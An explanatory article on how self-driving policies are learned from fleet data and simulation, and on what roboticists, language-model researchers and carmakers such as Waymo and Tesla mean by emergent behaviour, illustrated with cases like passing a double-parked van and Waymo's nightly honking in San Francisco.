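# Emergent and unexpected behaviour in learned driving policies

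## How a driving policy is learned from fleet data and simulation

A self-driving car's software uses camera images and other sensor readings to compute, many times a second, where the car should go next. For about two decades, engineers mostly wrote this software by hand, as rules. Many developers now train it instead, on recordings of human driving and on simulated traffic. Trained systems handle situations that no engineer described, but they also do things their engineers did not expect or did not want. People in the field disagree about whether such unplanned behaviour is the main benefit of learning or a hazard to eliminate, and much of the disagreement stems from how the training works.

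A driving policy is a function that maps observations to a planned path or to control commands such as steering and braking. It can be written as π(s) = a, where s is the situation as the sensors detect it and a is the action. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a policy built at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The policy takes a set of top-down images covering 80 by 80 metres, with the map, the route, the traffic lights and other road users drawn as simple shapes. It outputs ten points, a fifth of a second apart, that trace where the car should be over the next two seconds. A separate controller turns the points into steering and acceleration.

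Everything that follows uses the same example. A car is on a two-way street, and a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a row of parked cars. A competent human driver slows down, checks for oncoming traffic, crosses the centre line, passes the van and moves back in.

### Written and learned planners

A hand-written planner contains explicit code for going round an obstacle. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* documents an example from an open-source driving package. The module checks whether each object has stopped and for how long, how close it is to the car's path, and whether it stands near a crossing or a traffic light. If the object meets the conditions, the module shifts the path sideways, leaving at least 0.7 metres of clearance from a parked vehicle in the documented configuration. A vehicle that has stopped in the lane without pulling over, such as a double-parked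 van, counts as ambiguous, and the car goes round it only if a particular setting is switched on. Another setting determines whether the car may use the oncoming lane. An engineer can therefore identify exactly why the car passed the van or stayed behind it.

According to the Autoware documentation, rules of this kind are easy to design but cannot ensure a collision-free path in complex cases. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write more generally in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that the range of road situations has no practical limit, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones.

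A modular learned system keeps separate stages for perception (finding objects), prediction (forecasting their movements) and planning (choosing a path), but replaces some or all of the rules with trained networks. ChauffeurNet is modular because only its planner is learned from driving. The same system can also support both rule-based and learned planners. Autoware's *Planning component design* lists the rule-based planner as the default and a learned one as an option, and the same validation step checks the result from either.

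Engineers train an end-to-end system as one network, from sensor input to driving output. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines such a system as fully differentiable, which means that training can trace an error in the final path back through every layer and adjust all the layers together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that "end-to-end" describes how a network is trained and leaves its architecture open. Waymo trains the three large components of its current system together in this way, while Tesla stresses the simplicity of a single network, so the popular contrast between Waymo's rules and Tesla's neural network is mostly out of date. Separate components still make a system easier to inspect. If the car stays behind a van, Waymo's engineers can check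 whether the perception component located the van correctly, which is harder in a network without such a component.

### Imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The recordings, called fleet data, come from many cars in ordinary use or in testing. Each moment in a recording pairs a situation with what the human driver did next.

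Developers then have to choose which clips to use. Bansal and colleagues randomly sampled stretches of expert driving and removed those with long stops. They also excluded motorway driving because their images did not reach far enough ahead. That left about 26 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. These choices shape the policy. For example, the filtering would probably have removed a driver who waited behind a van for three minutes but kept one who went round it. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the commercial version of this step as curating examples of good driving. Outsiders can rarely check what that means in practice because, as Chen and colleagues observe, companies publish little about how they clean their data.

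The third ingredient is the loss, a number that grows with the distance between the policy's output and the human's. In the simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, training looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

average over all recorded pairs (s, a) of ℓ(π_θ(s), a)

Here ℓ is the chosen measure of distance. A training program runs through the clips, computes the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces it. If most drivers in the clips swung out around stopped vans, weights that produce a swing to the left (where traffic keeps right) give a lower loss than weights that produce a straight line into the van. The manoeuvre of going round a van exists only as a pattern in the weights, because the engineers' code just loads clips, measures distances and adjusts weights.

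Developers then look for situations the policy handles badly, gather more clips of them and train it again. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a loop in which developers train each new version partly on moments when a human driver corrected the previous one, then compare its planned paths with fleet recordings before releasing it.

Imitation alone did not reliably teach a policy to steer round a parked car. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 20 simulated scenarios, made from four locations and five starting speeds. The policy trained only by imitation hit the parked car about half the time, and in some of the other runs it stopped behind the car and stayed there. Small errors had carried it into positions that no expert had been in. To create training examples of such positions, the team took recorded paths, displaced the car by up to half a metre, rotated it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted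 a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. They also added penalties for any predicted overlap between the car and other objects or areas off the road, and ignored the imitation loss on a random half of the examples to give the penalties more weight. Only the version with all of these changes reliably went round the parked car, and it still collided in 10 per cent of the scenarios, some of which left too little time to steer clear.

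The experiment is old and small compared with present fleets, so it can't be used to estimate how often a current car hits anything. It does show what engineers contribute to a "learned" manoeuvre. They specified that the car must not overlap with objects and must stay on the road. The policy also had to resemble a human driver who was making progress, which left going around the objects as the remaining option.

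### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, without human examples, to increase a numerical score called the reward. Chen and colleagues found that almost all research on reinforcement learning for driving had stayed in simulation, because trial and error involves crashes and needs far more data than imitation does.

In a trial with the van, the simulator might place the car 50 metres behind it. The state is the position and speed of everything in the scene, and the action is a small change in steering or speed. After each action, the simulator moves the scene forward and returns a reward, perhaps a few points for progress and a large deduction for a collision. The policy is trained to maximise the total reward over the whole trial, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The car's actions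 in early trials are close to random. In some trials it hits the van, in many it sits still and earns nothing, and in a few it gets past by chance and earns points for the road beyond. The algorithm makes the actions that came before high totals more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of trials.

Again, nobody has written a rule to go round the van, but the reward contains decisions that are easy to overlook. If getting past the van earns 100 points, waiting earns nothing and a collision loses 900, an attempt with collision probability p has an expected score of 100(1 − p) − 900p, or 100 − 1,000p. This is positive whenever the risk is below 10 per cent. An engineer who picked 900 because it looked large has accepted any risk below that threshold without stating it. Raising the penalty to 99,900 lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent, but may also make the car wait behind vans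 for too long. Chen and colleagues warn that the simple rewards common in research, which combine progress with collision avoidance, can encourage risky driving.

In the 2024 revision of their survey, they also knew of no end-to-end policy trained by reinforcement learning alone that could compete with imitation. Combining the two works better. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are sympathetic to Tesla's approach, present a two-stage method as common practice. The policy first learns ordinary driving by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning on rare cases such as abrupt cut-ins and odd roadworks, many of them generated in simulation.

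Simulators can control the other traffic with simple rules, such as a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and a desired gap, or with models fitted to recorded traffic. In self-play, copies of the policy drive all or most of the simulated cars and learn from one another. The oncoming car that the policy meets while passing the van is then another copy, which is also rewarded for progress and loses points in a crash. Over many trials, the copies may settle into a convention, such as that the first car to reach the gap goes through. Nobody demonstrated or specified this convention, and it may or may not match what human drivers do on that street.

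### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, a policy proposes a path for each situation in a recording of human driving and is scored on how close that path is to the human's. The next situation comes from the recording, regardless of what the policy proposed. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, in simulation or on a road, so its next observation depends on where it has driven.

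Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies in opposite orders. On 10,000 recorded examples, Bansal and colleagues found that their plain imitation policy stayed closer to the human paths than their improved policy did, although it was by far the worse driver once it had control. Part of the reason is that an open-loop test doesn't penalise a policy for its own drift. There is also often more than one good way to handle a situation. If the recorded driver let two oncoming cars pass before going round the van, a policy that would have gone safely ahead of them scores worse.

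Closed-loop simulation has its own weakness in how it represents other road users. When Bansal and colleagues let their policy drive through recorded scenes, the other road users repeated their recorded movements. An oncoming driver in such a replay will not brake for a car that has crossed the centre line, so the test cannot show how the two would have responded to each other.

### Supervised and driverless systems

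The consequences of unexpected behaviour depend on whether someone is there to correct it. Unlike a driverless system, a supervised system needs a human who is ready to take over and remains responsible for the driving. British law makes a similar distinction. According to TechRadar's *Tesla forced to rename 'misleading' Full Self-Driving technology*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 only if it "does not need to be monitored or controlled by an individual".

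Tesla offers both supervised and driverless systems. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in its customers' cars, can handle a whole trip while the driver watches the road. Tesla now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry objected to the old name. Tesla's Robotaxi service is meant to be driverless, but it began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and supervision was removed gradually. As late as August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the cars there appeared to be running without supervision. *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (Teslarati, 2026) has since described public rides in two cities in a car that nobody on board could take over. In the San Francisco Bay Area, however, each Robotaxi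 still carries a safety driver (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*).

Waymo's commercial service is driverless and much larger. It operates in 15 American cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), and provides over 500,000 paid trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

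If a supervised car swings out from behind a van into the path of a cyclist, the driver is supposed to brake. A passenger in a car without pedals can't, so either the policy has to choose a safe action or a runtime monitor (a separate component that checks the planned action) has to replace an unsafe one.

### Unprogrammed, unanticipated, unpredictable

Discussions of surprising behaviour in self-driving cars tend to confuse three properties. Behaviour is unprogrammed if no one wrote a rule for it, unanticipated if the car's developers did not expect it, and unpredictable if people nearby cannot foresee it.

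ChauffeurNet's swerve around the parked car was unprogrammed, but Bansal and colleagues had anticipated it, since they built 20 scenarios to look for it. An onlooker would have expected it too. Nebot and Berrio Perez likewise claim only that the behaviour is unprogrammed when they write that large driving models respond suitably to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming. Tesla's engineers may well have expected these responses, because they had trained on clips of exactly such scenes.

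Rules do not guarantee predictability either. An Autoware car with the ambiguous-vehicle setting switched off will wait behind a double-parked van until the van moves. The car is programmed to do this, and developers can read about it in the manual, but a driver stuck behind the car has no way of knowing.

Some behaviour plausibly has all three properties. In two of the most extreme tests with a slow car ahead, the final ChauffeurNet policy tried to pass it too aggressively and grazed the left edge of the road. No rule required this, its developers listed such overtaking among its failures, and the driver of the slow car would have had little warning. Unlike the absence of a rule, though, unpredictability depends on the observer. A resident who has watched robotaxis pass delivery vans on her street every morning for a year can probably foresee much that would startle a visitor.

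## What roboticists mean by emergent behaviour

Roboticists call behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions among a robot's parts, or between the robot and its surroundings, rather than from any single part. The definition doesn't require learning, and most of the robots that gave the word this meaning did not learn.

### Reflexes and surroundings

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of simple imaginary machines. One has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving a wheel. If a wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the same side, a lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the vehicle veers right, away from the lamp, and slows down as the light gets weaker. If the wires are crossed, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it. Someone who saw only the movement would probably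 call the first vehicle timid and the second aggressive. Braitenberg argued that such machines are easy to invent but hard to work out from the outside, because observers tend to assume more machinery than there is.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built real robots along similar lines. In 1986 he proposed the subsumption architecture, which has no central planner. Several layers of simple behaviour run at the same time, and a higher layer can override the output of a lower one. Allen, his first robot of this kind, had three layers and moved on wheels, using sonar to measure distances.

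The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it. The push weakened with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushed four times as hard as a chair two metres away. Allen added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of the room until somebody approached, then moved away, avoiding the furniture.

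The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random heading and added this to the pushes, and the sum replaced the bottom layer's own direction. The stopping reflex carried on as before. The third layer used the sonar to look for distant places and set a heading towards one of them, which replaced the random heading. In simplified form, Allen's direction of travel was then

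h + Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where h is the heading from the upper layer, dᵢ is the distance to the i-th obstacle and uᵢ is an arrow pointing away from it. Since obstacles kept deflecting the robot, the third layer could not assume that Allen had gone where it was pointed. It tracked the distance actually travelled and corrected the heading.

A visitor would have seen a robot cross the room and go round a chair, but no layer of its program contained that route. The top layer gave the robot a heading, the bottom layer pushed it away from obstacles, and the resulting path depended on where the chair was. Moving the chair changed the path without any change to the program.

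Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels, used the term emergent functionality for cases like this, where a robot performs a function that none of its components is designed to perform. One of his examples is following a wall. Suppose a robot that drives forward has two reflexes. It bears left when anything on its right is closer than 40 centimetres, and it bears right when nothing on its right is within 60 centimetres. If it starts 70 centimetres from a wall on its right, it bears right until it is within 60 centimetres, continues at a slant until it is closer than 40, then bears left and moves away again. It therefore weaves along the wall, roughly half a metre away. The behaviour also depends on the surroundings, since the same reflexes make the robot keep going round a pillar or drive in circles in an empty hall.

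In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère quote Steels's reason for calling this emergent, which is that the robot neither senses nor uses the category "equidistance to the (left/right) wall". More generally, he counted a behaviour as emergent if describing it requires categories that aren't needed to describe the parts. A car going round a delivery van could also meet this standard. If the car steers away from objects and back towards its route, it will pass the van even if "overtake" appears nowhere in its software.

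### A test based on surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère thought that researchers were using the word too freely. When a bank's accounting program does something odd, they wrote, the programmer starts debugging, but when a group of simulated creatures does something odd, a researcher may record "emergent behavior" and never look for the cause. They proposed a test for awarding the label, modelled on Turing's test for machine intelligence. It assumes a designer and an observer, who can be the same person, and it has three conditions:

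- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** The observer knows this design fully but describes what the running system does as a whole, in a different language L2.
- **Surprise.** The causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The surprise must come from someone who knows the design, so a bystander's astonishment doesn't count. Langton's ant passes this test. It is an imaginary insect on a grid of black and white squares. On a white square, it paints the square black and turns right. On a black square, it paints the square white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant produces a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. The highway surprises even people who know both rules.

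The wall-following robot fails Ronald and colleagues' test, because anyone who knows its two reflexes can easily deduce that it will follow walls. Steels counts the same behaviour as emergent, and the two accounts differ only on whether surprise should matter.

A behaviour can also stop being surprising. In 1987 a computer graphics researcher showed a flock of simulated birds that followed three steering rules: avoid crowding neighbours, match their heading and stay near them. The flock parted round an obstacle and came together again. Ronald and colleagues considered this a clear case of emergence when it was first shown, but suggested that the same program no longer qualified because the technique had become common in computer graphics. They accepted that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is. They also asked how much effort it takes to close the gap between L1 and L2,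 so a surprise that disappears after a minute's thought counts for little.

A property that a system loses once people have read about it may be acceptable as a label in a research field, but it is of little use to a safety engineer. Ronald and colleagues mention a variation that would be more useful for cars, in which observers write down what they expect before they run the system. Developers could record how they expect a new driving policy to behave at a stopped van and compare this with what it does. This would show whether the behaviour was unanticipated, without anyone having to decide whether it was emergent.

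Two of the three, Ronald and Sipper, later applied the test to trained systems. Their paper *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001) considers neural networks that classify patterns, such as handwriting recognisers. L1 consists of the neurons, their connections and their weights, and L2 consists of the inputs and their classifications. An observer who knows every weight still cannot "fully explain, or predict without exact computation" how the network will classify a new input, so the network passes the test.

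By the same reasoning, when ChauffeurNet, Waymo's imitation-trained planner, goes round a parked car, its behaviour counts as emergent because nobody could derive the manoeuvre by reading its weights. Stopping at a red light also counts, for the same reason. The test separates trained planners from rule-based ones such as Autoware's, but it does not distinguish a trained planner's odd behaviour from its ordinary behaviour.

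One problem with the test is that it does not separate surprise at unfamiliar behaviour from surprise at behaviour people cannot explain. People stopped applying the label to simulated flocks once they got used to them, but applied it to neural networks because they could not explain them. People can get used to robotaxis passing vans long before anyone can derive the manoeuvre from the weights.

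Ronald and Sipper dealt with this partly by distinguishing three grades of surprise. Conventional engineering aims for the first, "unsurprise", as with a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. They illustrated the second, "unsurprising surprise", with an imagined engineer who evolves a litter-collecting robot's control program through repeated selection. In tests the robot picks up 72 per cent of the litter, but the engineer cannot fully explain how. They considered this unsurprising because the buyer and the engineer both expect the robot to work and know roughly how well. The third grade, "surprising surprise", leaves the observer utterly taken aback.

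A learned driving policy belongs in the middle grade at best. Ronald and Sipper concluded that only extremely rigorous testing can justify confidence in such a product, because emergent methods, unlike conventional ones, do not rest on theories with known limits. They gave anti-lock brakes as an example of a product that would benefit from the most advanced control methods but carries high legal risks if those methods fail.

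### Merging without a merging rule

Driving researchers have built on Brooks's layers. In *Complex self-driving behaviors emerging from affordance competition in layered control architectures*, Da Lio, Cherubini and colleagues describe a simulated car that joins a motorway although nobody programmed a merging manoeuvre.

Separate components of the software each evaluate one course of action, such as staying in the lane or moving to the lane on the left. For each combination of steering change r and acceleration change j that the car could make now, component i estimates the best reward it could expect from then on, Qᵢ(r, j). This produces a map with peaks where the controls are good. The software also predicts the paths of other road users, then lowers the value of any controls that would bring the car close to them and sets the value to zero where there would be a collision. It combines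 the maps by taking the highest weighted value at each point:

Q(r, j) = max over i of wᵢQᵢ(r, j)

The car uses the controls at or near the highest peak, and the software repeats the calculation as the scene changes. Designers can use the weights wᵢ to favour some actions, such as returning to the right-hand lane. One component covers the whole road regardless of lane rules, but its weight is so low that it determines the controls only when every legal option leads to a collision.

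In the merging test, the car is on course to collide with two vehicles on the motorway as it arrives from the ramp. Their predicted paths rule out the part of the map where the car would keep its speed, so the highest remaining peak is at a lower speed. The car slows and drops in behind them. Once a gap opens, the peak moves back towards higher speeds and the car accelerates onto the motorway. Other researchers had written an algorithm specifically for this manoeuvre, and it has to create a phantom obstacle to make the car give way. Da Lio and colleagues ran their own software under the same range of starting positions and speeds, and it adapted the car's speed on the ramp in every condition.

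Another of their tests is closer to the delivery van example. The simulated car is in a lane 25 metres wide, with a stationary vehicle ahead and a moving car close behind on each side. About 8.5 seconds into the run, the software detects the obstacle and plans to pass it on the right. By 9.6 seconds the car on the right is too close for that, so the software plans to stop behind the obstacle instead. At 12 seconds the car on the left has gained enough speed to leave room behind it, and the simulated car follows it past the obstacle. A conventional planner the team had would have stopped behind the stationary vehicle, despite the room on either side.

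All this is emergent by Steels's standard, since only an observer needs the descriptions "merge" and "let the other car go first". It probably would not satisfy Ronald and colleagues, because a paragraph is enough to explain it and little surprise remains. Da Lio and colleagues remark that the behaviours, although not programmed, look like what one might logically expect. The behaviours are also fairly easy to inspect, because an engineer can look at the maps to find which alternatives the software evaluated and why it didn't select them. Emergent behaviour therefore need not be opaque.

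The evidence is thin, however. It consists mainly of six kinds of scenario, all in simulation. Da Lio and colleagues call it anecdotal and do not claim that the behaviour would be correct in every situation. The successful runs are too few to show how often the highest peak on the map would be a bad choice, which a driver relying on this software would want to know.

### Honking at night

The best-known case of emergence among real driverless cars is the honking of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. In late July 2024, Waymo began keeping robotaxis in a car park beside blocks of flats there. According to The Star's *Her livestream of honking robotaxis got Waymo to fix them* (2024), dozens of cars tried to leave at about two o'clock each morning, blocked one another and honked. They did much the same when they returned at about four.

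Waymo attributed the honking to a recently introduced feature that sounds the horn when another car gets too close while reversing towards a Waymo, according to a spokesperson quoted by Tangalakis-Lippert in *Mystery of midnight honking by Waymo robotaxis solved*. The spokesperson said the feature had worked well in the city, but Waymo "didn't quite anticipate" how often this would happen in its own car parks. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director, later said on Tung's livestream that the feature was meant to reduce collisions, including those that were not Waymo's fault, as Pena reported in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (2024). The company also told NBC Bay Area that each car had failed to recognise its neighbour as another Waymo and had honked as it would at a human driver.

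On a street, this feature produces an occasional honk when someone backs towards a waiting robotaxi, and the driver hears it and stops. In the car park, the reversing cars had nobody inside to hear the horn, and dozens of them were manoeuvring in a small space, so the condition for honking kept recurring. heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions. The Star reported that seeing another Waymo could be enough to make a car back up, which would bring it closer to whatever was behind it and could set off the next horn.

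The first software fix did not solve the problem. Tung told The Verge that several cars missed the car park the following night, in a story Digitpatrox reposted as *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. Waymo then changed the software again, and by the time Nihalani appeared on 19 August, the neighbours reported that the honking had stopped.

The honking need not have been learned. Waymo has not explained whether a written rule or a trained network decides when to honk, but one written rule would be enough: if a vehicle is reversing towards the car and is too close, sound the horn. Many cars following that rule in a tight car park will make a lot of noise. Emergent and learned are therefore separate properties, although behaviour can have both, as with the road conventions that may form in self-play.

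The case also shows why it matters which behaviour one is describing. Waymo intended each honk, but it had not programmed or anticipated the nightly chorus of honking. A test of one car among human drivers would not have revealed it either. The neighbours found the noise unpredictable only at first, and after a week they knew roughly when it would start. By the standard of Ronald and colleagues, the chorus was barely emergent, because the surprise disappears as soon as someone explains the reversing feature.

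### Emergence as a jump with scale

Researchers who work on language models use the word differently. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On some tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, models scored near zero or near chance until they reached a certain size, then improved steeply. An ability is emergent in this sense because it appears abruptly as models get larger, whether or not any parts interact.

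In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰, which goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent as p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The ability seems to appear suddenly under a metric that accepts only perfect answers, but improves gradually under one that gives credit for each digit. Schaeffer and colleagues found that several apparent jumps in language models smoothed out under metrics that gave partial credit, and they produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing strict metrics.

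Wei has replied that for many tasks people want the exact answer. That is true, and a user who needs correct sums does experience a jump. But the objection Wei was answering still makes the jump much less mysterious, because a developer who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have predicted it.

Driving can create the same illusion. If a trip involves 100 independent manoeuvres and a policy handles each one correctly 99 per cent of the time, it completes 37 per cent of trips without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it completes 90 per cent without an error. Passengers might well think the new version had suddenly learned to drive, although its reliability at each manoeuvre had improved only slightly.

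Waymo researchers have measured how driving performance changes with scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models, from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As the training compute C increased, the best achievable loss fell along a smooth curve:

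L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

Here b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that more compute does not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues could not determine whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the data. They found that the best driving model for a given amount of compute is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and needs correspondingly more data. One explanation they offer is that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model has to train on a lot of it to encounter less common situations.

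They then adapted models from this series to plan a car's path along a given route, and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements and others reacted to the car. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures also fell smoothly as compute increased, even though a strict pass-or-fail score can create a jump. This suggests that open-loop scores can be a reasonable guide to closed-loop driving when models differ only in scale. Earlier comparisons, including the one with ChauffeurNet, found that the two kinds of test gave conflicting results, but they compared models that differed in other ways too.

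So the study gives no sign that driving ability as a whole appears abruptly, though it is weaker evidence about individual abilities. The failure count is a total over many scenarios, so it could fall smoothly even if models suddenly became able to pass double-parked vans at one size and to handle roadworks at another. The compute budgets covered little more than two orders of magnitude, which Baniodeh and colleagues caution is too few to establish a law for the driving metrics. Models were also scored on their resemblance to the human driver, so one that found a safe and much quicker way past the van would have failed the scenario.

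In another experiment, they varied the number of possible futures that each model generated for a scene, from 8 to 1,024, before grouping them into six. With more samples, smaller models covered a wider range of manoeuvres and became competitive with larger ones, up to a point. A manoeuvre that seems to be missing from a small model may therefore be present but rare, and appear only with enough samples.

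## The view that behaviour nobody wrote is the main benefit

Some developers regard unprogrammed behaviour as the main reason to train a driving policy. They argue that good driving consists largely of small judgements that people make easily but cannot put into rules, so a car that follows only written rules will always drive worse than one that has learned from human drivers. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, made this case in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk given that October at the computer-vision conference ICCV. Alex Kendall has made a similar argument since he founded the British company Wayve in 2017. On a drive round London, he said of the car's speed and choice of lane that "none of this is hand-programmed" (Fortune, 2025).

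### Judgements that are hard to write down

Tesla's software used to have separate perception and planning stages, which Elluswamy said were much easier to debug. His team gave them up because "codifying human values is really difficult". Most of these values are ordinary preferences. A car approaching an obstacle at 50 km/h can brake gently at 2 m/s², which takes about 48 metres and seven seconds, or it can wait and brake at 4 m/s², which takes half the distance and half the time. Both are safe. Braking later saves time but is less comfortable, and according to Elluswamy the right compromise changes with speed and situation.

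One of his clips shows a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its lane. The car passes the puddle by moving into the oncoming lane, which is empty and visible for a long way. Elluswamy said this choice is obvious to anyone looking at the scene, but that it's hard to write code that weighs the unpleasantness of a puddle against the risk of driving on the wrong side. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he called this a "tiny trolley problem", after the philosophy puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. His solution is to train on human driving, so that "the robots learn values that are aligned with what humans value", as Teslarati quotes him.

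Two other clips show birds in the road. In one, a Tesla waits for some chickens to cross, including a straggler, and then drives on. In the other, the car reverses and goes round a group of geese that are standing still. The second car was empty and using Smart Summon, which brings a parked Tesla to its owner. Elluswamy attributes the difference to subtle cues in the birds' leg movements that show whether they intend to cross. However, the clips show only what the cars did, and a policy that responded only to whether the birds were moving might have done the same.

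### Why hand-set costs struggle

A planner with hand-set costs generates several candidate paths and scores each one:

J(path) = w₁f₁(path) + w₂f₂(path) + …

Each f measures something an engineer has named, such as time in the oncoming lane or metres of standing water, and each weight w represents how bad that is. The planner picks the path with the lowest total.

Suppose that driving through the puddle costs 20 and using the oncoming lane costs 50. The car will then drive through every such puddle. If the engineer lowers the second cost to 10, the car will swing out round every puddle, even on a blind bend. The engineer can instead set that cost at 10 if the lane seems empty and 1,000 if a car is coming, but on a blind bend the sensors can't detect a car hidden by the bend, so the cost stays at 10. As Elluswamy pointed out in the later talk, detecting no oncoming cars means little if the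 view is blocked. The formula therefore needs another term for visibility. If passing the puddle takes four seconds at 10 m/s, and an oncoming car might be doing 15 m/s, the sensors must cover 100 metres of clear road.

How bad it is to drive through the puddle also depends on the depth of the water, the speed of the car and whether there is someone on the pavement to splash. Ten such conditions, each either true or false, can combine in 1,024 ways, and the weights have to give a sensible result in all of them. A short list of priorities has the same problem. For emergencies, Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* suggests weighting general rules such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. If avoiding obstacles outweighs staying in the lane, the car's behaviour at a puddle depends on whether someone has classified puddles as obstacles.

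In the bird example, if the perception stage passes the planner only each object's type, position and velocity, a chicken pausing before it crosses and a goose resting in the same place produce almost identical inputs, although the car should respond differently. Elluswamy asked whether engineers were supposed to build a "chicken leg detector". Waymo has built something close to one for people, and its *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes locating points on the body so that the system can recognise a person from just a leg or an arm and estimate what they will do next. Engineers can add this kind of detail to an interface only if they think of it first.

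A rule-based planner could still handle the puddle. The visibility condition above would take a few lines of code, and Autoware's avoidance module already has a setting for using the oncoming lane. Elluswamy's argument is stronger as a claim about the number of such cases, since training on enough human driving can cover some that no engineer would have listed. Even then, it only supports using a learned planner, and a learned planner such as ChauffeurNet doesn't require a single network from camera to steering.

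Imitating human drivers also raises the question of whose values the car learns. In the World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that self-driving cars shouldn't drive like people, because people drive in ethically troubling ways. He cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white pedestrians, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A policy trained on those drivers could learn to yield unequally without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. Tesla could reply that it selects good driving to train on, but then the values come partly from whoever selects the clips. This is Himmelreich's other objection, that imitation still leaves engineers making decisions about safety and mobility that affect everyone.

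### Emergent properties and European rules

Tesla has used a similar argument to seek exemptions from European regulations. Tesla's *Article 39* presents safety evidence for FSD (Supervised) and is named after the EU provision for approving new technology that existing rules do not accommodate. According to Tesla, the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans", and good driving is among the "natural emergent properties" of this learning. Tesla's examples are collision avoidance, anticipation, safe distances, compliance with traffic rules and signals, predictability and smoothness. Tesla also says the system is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it computes its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization".

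"Emergent" here means little more than "unprogrammed", since Tesla trained for the properties on its list and must have anticipated them. Any bad habits the network learned from its training clips would be emergent in the same sense, but Tesla lists only good properties.

The claim of incompatibility rests on confusing how the policy works with what the car does. A limit on sideways acceleration, for instance, can apply to any car, because an inspector only has to measure the acceleration. Tesla wants permission for the car to exceed that limit, to start manoeuvres without asking the driver to hold the wheel, and to exceed the speed limit in some traffic. A rule-based system designed to do these things would need the same exemptions. Learning does make it harder to check compliance, since a regulator can't establish from the weights that the car will always stay within a limit. Tesla also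 argues more directly that the limits prevent the car from taking safe and intuitive actions that it has learned, which tests could confirm or refute.

### A pedestrian behind a bus

In *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*, a March 2026 interview on the Cheeky Pint podcast, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov described a behaviour that had surprised him. A Waymo car in San Francisco was waiting at a red light when a bus crossed in front of it and stopped, partly blocking the car's lane. The light turned green and the car began to edge round the bus. The software then detected a pedestrian on the far side, and the car slowed and went wider. Soon after, a pedestrian came out from behind the bus.

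Dolgov told Cheeky Pint that he couldn't believe the log when he first looked at it. The cameras couldn't see through the bus because of reflections and passengers, and radar shouldn't pass through a large metal box. He suspected noise or a coincidence, but the car's peripheral lidars had "bounced under the bus" and picked up a faint, noisy reflection of the pedestrian's moving feet.

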